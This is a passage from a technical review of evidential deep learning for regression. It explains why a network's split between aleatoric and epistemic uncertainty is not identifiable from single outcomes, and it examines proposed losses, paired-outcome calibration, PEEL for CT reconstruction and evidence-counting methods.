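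In this test, the total uncertainty was too small when noise made up over 90% of each recording. The average aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties were 5.69 and 4.73. The paper defines both as variances, so the total is about 10.4. The average absolute error was 5.27, so the average squared error was at least 5.27², or 27.8. The predicted variance was therefore too small by a factor of at least about 2.7. Liu and colleagues leave the evaluation of calibration to future work.

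### Why a good ranking does not validate the split

Setting ν to 0.05 for every input in any trained evidential network, and adjusting β to stay on the equal-likelihood curve, makes about 95% of the variance epistemic. Setting ν to 20 instead makes about 5% epistemic. Both versions give the same predictions and the same total uncertainty. They also rank the inputs in the same order by epistemic uncertainty, because it equals the total divided by 1 + ν, and ν is the same for every input. Every rank correlation, rejection curve and AUC in these studies would therefore be identical for the two versions.

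So a network that has learned nothing about the difference between noise and ignorance can still have an excellent epistemic ranking, provided its total uncertainty is good. A correct epistemic estimate could even do worse on such tests. Suppose these are the true variances for two inputs:

| Input | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, noisy but well studied | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
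| B, quiet but unfamiliar | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A score does better on a test of error ranking if it puts A first, because A has larger errors, but the correct epistemic ranking puts B first. Which order is useful depends on the decision. Someone who wants to withhold unreliable predictions should withhold A, while someone choosing where to collect more data should choose B, because more data would hardly improve the prediction for A. Only the choice of where to collect data requires the epistemic part, but researchers often judge scores meant for that choice by how well they rank errors.

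Detecting unfamiliar inputs is closer to what epistemic uncertainty means, but the Gaussian network in the depth experiment also did this using only a variance. A more informative test would use inputs on which the two rankings disagree, or at least also rank the same predictions by total uncertainty, which takes almost no extra computation because the network has already calculated the numbers.

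### The case for a cheap ranking

The method is still useful for choosing which predictions a person should review, and Meinert and colleagues defend it for this purpose. A user can send the most uncertain tenth for review without trusting any of the estimated variances. The score need not measure epistemic uncertainty, as long as it is high where the network is likely to be wrong.

The other argument for e²IP is speed. At the speeds in the liquid-water table, a million steps of a simulation with 1,000 atoms would take about 28 hours with e²IP and 129 hours with the ensemble. Xu and colleagues point out that active learning often repeats training dozens of times, and estimate that a single-network method could save months.

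The saving is smaller for some uses. A chemist could run the simulation with one network and apply the ensemble only to every thousandth configuration. This would add very little time, although the ensemble would still take more compute to train. The single network is most useful when the uncertainty is needed at every step, for example to steer a simulation or stop it before it collapses.

The argument is also stronger where the data have little noise. In a potential trained on careful calculations, a large error nearly always means that the network still has something to learn, so running a new calculation makes sense even if the score is only a proxy for total error. With noisy outcomes, the same score can lead an active learner to keep sampling inputs where more data won't help.

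Depression scores are a harder case still, because a badly wrong estimate with low uncertainty gets no review, which is worse than a clinician spending time on an unnecessary one. The average error of 2.12 points in the least uncertain quarter of estimates is encouraging, but a clinic would need to know how often severe cases in that quarter get mild scores.

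## Attempts at repair: new losses and new measurements

Choosing where to collect more data requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty separate from data noise, so an evidential network needs some basis for setting ν. Some researchers have changed the loss, which can favour one point on the equal-likelihood curve but provides no evidence that it is the right one. Others have added a measurement whose expected value changes along the curve, such as a second outcome for the same input.

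We can check any new loss term by substituting β = cν/(1 + ν), which keeps the network on the curve. If ν drops out of the formula, the term can't determine the split. Otherwise it does determine one, and we can ask what that split depends on.

### Keeping the prediction from stalling

Oh and Shin (2021), in *Improving Evidential Deep Learning via Multi-task Learning*, noticed that an evidential network sometimes fits sparse data badly. It can lower its loss by becoming more uncertain instead of correcting γ. The slope of the negative log-likelihood with respect to γ is

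−(2α + 1)(y − γ) / (2c + (y − γ)²)

and they proved that it goes to zero as ν does. For the training point used earlier (γ = 0, ν = 1, α = 3, β = 2 and an outcome of 2), the slope has a size of 1.17. Lowering ν to 1/9 reduces it to 0.32.

Oh and Shin attribute this to high epistemic uncertainty, but ν affects the slope only through c. If β falls to 0.4 along with ν, the network stays on the curve and the slope is 1.17 again, even though 90% of the variance is now epistemic. A wide predictive distribution stalls the prediction, whatever the reason for the width. Nix and Weigend had the same problem when their variance output adapted too early.

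The remedy is to add the squared error (y − γ)² to the loss. When this error is large, the added term can push the shared weights in a different direction from the likelihood, which is widening the distribution at the same time. Oh and Shin therefore make the term linear in |y − γ| once the squared error passes a threshold. The threshold is the smallest squared error in the current batch at which the likelihood starts to lower ν or α. For the training point alone, the two candidates are 1.33 and 1.58, so the threshold is 1.33. The point's squared error is 4, so the added term's slope in γ has magnitude 2.31 instead of 4.

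Both thresholds depend only on α and c, and the added term contributes no gradient to ν, α or β, so it fails the check. The original penalty, which Oh and Shin keep, still determines ν. The added term may affect ν indirectly, because a network that learns faster makes smaller errors, and the penalty then pushes ν down less.

The method improves predictions moderately well. It had a lower RMSE than the original on six of the nine UCI datasets and a lower NLL on seven. The largest gain was on Yacht, where the RMSE fell from 1.57 to 1.03. On three datasets that measure how strongly drugs bind to proteins, the calibration error fell from 0.184 to 0.156, from 0.077 to 0.066 and from 0.018 to 0.015. Adding the plain squared error gave more accurate predictions on all three, but worse calibration than the original on two.

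Oh and Shin also tested the network on unfamiliar drug–protein pairs. The epistemic estimates rose while the aleatoric ones stayed about the same, which they take as evidence that the network can separate the two. The result does show that ν fell on unfamiliar pairs, which is useful for detecting them. But Oh and Shin had no known noise level to compare the estimates with, so the result can't show that either estimate was the right size.

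### Evidence near its lower limit

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* addresses a different way that training can stall. The network computes α as 1 + softplus(z) from a raw output z, so when α is near 1, the slope of the loss with respect to z is about α − 1 times its slope with respect to α. At α = 1.01, that factor is about a hundredth. The paper says that ν and β behave similarly, but ν does not. If ν approaches zero while the other parameters stay fixed, the slope of the likelihood loss with respect to the raw output behind ν approaches −½, which is enough to raise ν again.

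The proposed extra term is

−λ₁ |y − γ| log(exp(α − 1) − 1)

The logarithm undoes the softplus and returns z, so the term is −λ₁|y − γ|z. It raises z at a rate proportional to the error, however close α is to 1.

The new term is an odd one to combine with the evidence regulariser, because it raises α where the prediction is wrong, and the regulariser lowers α in the same places. If λ₁ is larger than λ, the combined loss has no minimum, because for any prediction that isn't exact, it keeps falling as α grows, provided that c grows in proportion. Neither ν nor β appears in the new term, so it doesn't affect the split directly either.

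The reported calibration is much better with the new loss, though. On the indoor depth data, with networks deliberately started near α = 1, the calibration error was 0.226 with the original loss and 0.024 with the new one. With an ordinary start, the errors were 0.137 and 0.029. Part of this gap comes from a weak baseline, because Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033 for the original loss on the same dataset. The new term clearly helps a network that starts near α = 1, but the evidence that it helps a well-trained one is weaker.

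Liu and colleagues mention another variant, by Wu and colleagues (2024), that also adds a non-saturating regulariser, here to counter a contraction of the evidence.

### A penalty that sets the noise level

A more recent penalty does depend on the position along the curve. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) multiplies the error by a KL divergence between the network's NIG and a reference NIG. Amini and colleagues had rejected this kind of penalty because the divergence from zero evidence is undefined. The new version avoids the problem by copying γ and ν from the network's output into the reference. It sets the reference α to 1, and the user chooses the reference β, written β₀, for each task. According to the glucose paper, this penalty did better than the original in physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy known equations.

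Since the reference copies ν, one might expect the penalty to leave ν alone. But it acts on β, and on the equal-likelihood curve β and ν move together. For a given α, the divergence contains β only in the terms log β + αβ₀/β, whose sum is smallest at β = αβ₀. On the curve, this gives

aleatoric = αβ₀/(α − 1), ν = αβ₀/(c − αβ₀)

as long as αβ₀ is less than c. If it isn't, the penalty drives ν to infinity.

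For the curve with α = 3 and c = 4, choosing β₀ = 1 gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 1.5 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.5, while β₀ = 0.4 gives 0.6 and 1.4. This improves on the original penalty, which has its minimum at ν = 0, because β₀ has a clear meaning. It represents the user's estimate of the noise in the outcomes, and the network assigns the remaining variance to epistemic uncertainty. If the user knows the noise, for example from a sensor's specification, the split can be right. If the noise varies between inputs and the user doesn't know how, the network will assign extra noise to epistemic uncertainty, as it did when we fixed β by hand.

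None of these losses makes ν identifiable from the outcomes.

### What a second outcome reveals

Suppose we observe two outcomes that share one mean and one variance:

y₁ = μ + ε₁, y₂ = μ + ε₂

The two noise terms are independent once σ² is given, so they don't contribute to the covariance. Under an NIG,

Cov(y₁, y₂) = Var(μ) = β/(ν(α − 1))

Dividing by the total variance, β(1 + 1/ν)/(α − 1), gives the correlation:

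Corr(y₁, y₂) = 1/(1 + ν)

This equals the epistemic share of the variance. The difference between the outcomes gives the data-noise share, because μ cancels and ½E[(y₁ − y₂)²] = E[σ²]. Pairs are distributed very differently under the three splits that a single outcome could not tell apart. The last two columns show the negative log-likelihood of two pairs under each split.

| ν | Covariance | Correlation | Half the mean squared difference | Pair (2, 2) | Pair (2, −2) |
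|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.71 | 5.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.03 | 6.38 |
| 1/9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.99 | 10.89 |

A single outcome of 2 has a negative log-likelihood of 2.52 in every row. Two outcomes of 2 favour the bottom row, where the noise is small and both outcomes lie near a mean that is far from γ. Outcomes of 2 and −2 favour the top row. One pair is weak evidence, but over many pairs the likelihood is highest at the correct ν.

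An evidential network could learn from pairs of outcomes without any penalty term. The likelihood of a pair is the Student-t probability of y₁ multiplied by the Student-t probability of y₂ after Bayes' rule has updated the NIG with y₁. The update moves the prediction from γ to (νγ + y₁)/(ν + 1), a fraction 1/(1 + ν) of the way to the first outcome. This fraction is one tenth at ν = 9 and nine tenths at ν = 1/9. Training on pairs raises the loss when the prediction moves too much or too little.

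### The error that pairs measure

The covariance has a concrete meaning when the network makes the same prediction for several inputs. In the house-price example, the inputs didn't include which way a house faced, so the prediction of 300 (in thousands) was always 3 away from the true average, and the total variance was 10. Suppose each house could be sold twice under the same conditions. Both prices of a south-facing house would tend to be above 300, and both prices of a north-facing one below it. The covariance between the two prices would be 9 and the correlation 0.9, so ν = 1/9, which gives the noise its true variance of 1.

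*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* proves for regression in general that if a network's predictions for pairs of outcomes are calibrated, the predicted covariance equals the variance of the true means over all the inputs that the network treats alike. Both outcomes must come from the same input, including any features that the network ignores. The prices of two different houses on the street would have a covariance of zero. Copying each price to make a pair doesn't work either, because the copies are identical and the covariance becomes the total variance, 10.

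The covariance between pairs differs from the variance of a Bayesian posterior. After many sales, a Bayesian who wrongly believed that direction didn't matter would be almost certain of the average price, so the posterior variance would be near zero. The covariance would remain at 9 until someone changed the model.

In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) argue that epistemic uncertainty should include such errors. They define it as the excess risk, which for squared error is (prediction − true mean)². They illustrate the problem with a Gaussian process whose uncertainty band misses the true function in a gap between the data. With five more points, the standard deviation falls to almost zero everywhere, so a learner using it would have no reason to explore the gap.

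Pairs can estimate the excess risk directly, because the average of (y₁ − γ)(y₂ − γ) is (μ − γ)². For the pebble, five readings gave γ = 12.5 and a posterior variance of 0.61. If the pebble weighs 13 grams, fresh pairs of readings would give an average product of 0.25. If it weighs 12.5 grams, they would give zero, although someone with only the five readings would still be right to be unsure of the weight. The average product matches the posterior variance only when both are averaged over many pebbles whose weights and noise follow the prior.

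DEUP estimates the excess risk by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted squared error. Without a noise estimate, the predicted error is only an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. In some regression tasks, Lahlou and colleagues estimated the noise from pairs of outcomes at the same input, by training a network to predict (y₁ − y₂)².

### Letting a network cheat

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) developed pair prediction for classification. Their network predicts one answer to a question, then predicts a second, independent answer given the first. If the network has learned the true distribution of answers, the first answer doesn't change its prediction of the second, so the size of any change measures model uncertainty.

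Suppose a network gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. If it knows the coin is fair, seeing one head changes nothing. If the coin might equally well land heads 90% or 10% of the time, one head should raise the predicted chance of another to 82%. The epistemic variance is then

0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

which is the square of 0.4, the true distance between 50% and either coin. Johnson and colleagues proved that a network calibrated on pairs always gives the right variance in this sense, averaged over the inputs it can't distinguish. They call this second-order calibration. The proof makes no assumption about the form of the true relation.

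The experiment tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. With that many labels per photograph, the network's probabilities can be compared with the actual spread of human answers. The harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. In the table, a good method has a predicted variance close to its actual squared error.

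| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential classifier | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair network with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

In this comparison, the other methods received the same two labels per image, but as separate examples, so the advantage comes from the pairing and not from extra labels. The ensemble's estimated variance was the same on both tasks, although its error nearly tripled. The evidential method was the Dirichlet classifier of Sensoy and colleagues, which also fitted the data badly, so the table doesn't measure how far off an NIG model would be.

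Pair prediction still depends on calibration. Some of the networks overfitted the small dataset and predicted negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with a small penalty. The guarantee is also an average over inputs like those in the data, so it doesn't cover an outdoor scene given to a network trained on pairs of indoor depths.

### More than two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) extends the idea from two labels per input to any number k. In its example, a network gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may be obvious cases and half obviously fine, with the network unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the answers are yes in both situations. With two independent opinions per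 scan, the doctors disagree about half the ambiguous scans but never about the obvious ones.

A predictor is higher-order calibrated if the distribution over probabilities that it outputs matches the distribution of true probabilities across all inputs that receive that output. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true noise over those inputs. With k labels per input, one can recover the first k moments of this distribution (mean, variance and so on), so two labels are enough to measure uncertainty with the Brier entropy, which is quadratic in the probabilities. Recovering the full distribution takes many more labels. For yes-or-no outcomes, the guaranteed error shrinks as 1/√k, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 100 labels per input.

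The method can also be applied to an existing network without changing it. The inputs are grouped by the network's prediction, k labels are collected for each input in a sample from each group, and the observed spread of labels becomes the new output. By the paper's bound, about 1,000 pairs per group are enough to estimate the distribution of yes-or-no pairs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With ten classes, it takes about 8,000. The theory covers only discrete outcomes, but separating training from measurement would suit regression too, since a laboratory could keep its large dataset of single measurements and repeat only a few.

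### PEEL: measuring noise with repeated scans

Wang's PEEL gets the missing information from a simulator. A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a standard algorithm called filtered backprojection turns them into a noisy image. PEEL's network cleans up this image in three stages:

1. The network learns to predict the clean image from one noisy image, using only the Student-t likelihood. It outputs γ, α and c for every pixel, and Wang then freezes its weights.
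2. A simulator scans each training object 32 more times with fresh noise. The frozen network processes every scan, and the variance of γ at each pixel becomes a label, u. A small additional output learns to predict u from a single scan.
3. Algebra gives the remaining parameters. With V = c/(α − 1) for the total variance, β = (α − 1)u and ν = u/(V − u).

The formulas require u to be less than V, and Wang counts pixels that break this condition as failures. The method uses no evidence penalty, reference prior or weight for balancing two losses.

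Wang tested PEEL at five radiation doses on 32 × 32 pixel images of 30 simulated objects that the network had not seen. The rank correlation between the predicted u and the variance over 400 fresh scans ranged from 0.832 at the lowest dose to 0.951 at the highest, and between 98.8% and 99.6% of pixels met the condition. So a single scan contains enough information to show where repeated scans would vary most.

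The sizes were less accurate. The typical error in log u was 0.44 at the middle dose and 0.95 at the lowest, or factors of about 1.6 and 2.6. Such errors can greatly distort ν. If V is 2 and the true u is 1, ν should be 1, but a u that is 1.6 times too large gives ν = 4. Wang ran the experiment with only one random seed and had no reference values for ν, β or the epistemic uncertainty.

### Is the variance over scans the aleatoric term?

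PEEL's algebra would be correct if u were the noise variance of the same outcome that V describes, but u describes a different outcome. In the first stage, the outcome is the clean pixel, and V measures how much its value could vary given one scan. The simulator instead keeps the clean image fixed and measures how much the network's output varies between scans.

A Gaussian example shows the difference. Suppose clean pixel values vary between objects with mean 0 and variance 4, and each scan adds noise with variance 4. The best possible prediction of the clean value is half the scanned value, and the clean value still has a variance of 2 around that prediction. More training data would not reduce this variance, so all of it is aleatoric.

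If we repeat the scan, the output varies by only half the noise, so its variance is 1. PEEL would therefore report an aleatoric uncertainty of 1 and an epistemic uncertainty of 1, even though the network has nothing left to learn. The epistemic value is the average squared bias that comes from halving the scanned value.

More noise makes the discrepancy worse. If the noise variance triples to 12, the best prediction is a quarter of the scanned value and V rises to 3, all of it aleatoric. But PEEL's aleatoric estimate, the variance of the output, would fall to 12/16 = 0.75, because the network now relies less on the scan.

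The variance over scans is still useful because it shows a radiologist which parts of an image would change if the patient had another scan. It also determines a unique NIG, but its two parts are closer to the variance and squared bias of a reconstruction than to data noise and lack of knowledge. Nix and Weigend's laser didn't have this problem because the known rounding error was in the outcome itself.

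### Counting the evidence

Another approach is to give the network a real count of observations. *HERE* (2026), a mapping method for robots, stores evidence and summary statistics in a grid over the space the robot explores and updates the NIG by Bayes' rule, as we did for the pebble. *ELECTRIC* (2026), another CT method, describes NIG parameters output directly by a network as "operational evidential quantities" and offers the Bayes' rule update as a more Bayesian alternative. The update helps only if n is a count of actual observations. If n is itself a network output, it is no better determined than ν was.

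Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested whether a network can learn to estimate such a count. The network predicted the next character in *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight by outputting a Dirichlet with separate values for its mean and its total evidence, S. Only the mean affects the predicted probabilities, so S can change without changing the likelihood, like ν along the equal-likelihood curve. For 80% of the eight-character contexts, an extra loss trained S to match the number of times the context occurs in the training text. Wang withheld the counts for the other 20% but still trained the network to predict their next characters.

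Without the count loss, S carried no information about the counts beyond what the network's confidence already gave. On the withheld contexts, the partial rank correlation was 0.001 with either ordinary cross-entropy or a standard evidential loss, and 0.201 with the count loss. Wang also compared pairs of contexts with the same predicted character and similar confidence, where one context had occurred at most twice and the other at least 20 times. The network trained with the count loss gave more evidence to the frequent context in 82% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

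It also detected contexts that never occurred in the training text, with an AUC of 0.772. The ordinary entropy of the prediction scored 0.490, no better than chance. Accuracy fell slightly, from 48.7% to 48.3%.

The learned evidence was less useful for other purposes. Because most contexts are rare, always guessing the same count gave a lower error on the withheld contexts (0.304 on a log scale) than the network did (0.575). The network beat this constant when Wang gave common and rare contexts equal weight, and on contexts that occurred at least 20 times. Sorting predictions by S was also a poor way to find mistakes. It scored 0.515, compared with 0.283 for entropy, on a measure of the error rate as one accepts more predictions, where lower is better. More than half of the mistakes were on contexts the network had seen, since a familiar context can still have several plausible continuations.

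The experiment used only one novel and one small network, but it clearly shows that a label can give evidence a meaning. That meaning is narrow, because S only ranks strings by how often they have occurred. The method relies on counting exact repeats in text. A house-price dataset has no such repeats, so someone would first have to decide which houses are similar enough to count as observations of the same thing.

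### The price of more information

A laboratory that can make 10,000 measurements can measure 10,000 inputs once or 5,000 inputs twice. Measuring twice covers fewer inputs but gives information about the noise. Repeats are least informative where model uncertainty is already small. If ν is 9, the correlation between paired measurements is 0.1, and with roughly Gaussian outcomes it takes about 400 pairs to estimate this with a standard error of 0.05. If ν is 99, the correlation is 0.01, and the same relative precision takes about 40,000 pairs. A modest number of repeats can therefore reveal that model uncertainty is large, but many more are needed to measure it precisely when it is small.

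The repeats must also be independent. Two readings from a miscalibrated scale share the same calibration error, so using their covariance to estimate epistemic uncertainty counts that error as epistemic. Comparing two valuations of a house measures disagreement between valuers, which may be quite different from the variation in sale prices.

Repeated scans are easy to produce with a simulator. PEEL used 16,000 simulated scans for its labels alone, 32 for each of 100 training objects at each of five doses. Doing the same on a real scanner would mean exposing each patient to radiation 32 times at each dose setting, so in practice the labels would come from a simulator, and their accuracy would depend on how well it models the scanner's noise.

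Some outcomes can be observed only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health, and they consider this limit inherent to the problem. An ensemble can still estimate epistemic uncertainty in such cases, though this requires training several networks. A single network can then learn to imitate the ensemble so that predictions remain fast. But the ensemble's members can all make the same mistake, and a patient's single outcome isn't enough to tell whether that mistake or chance explains the error.
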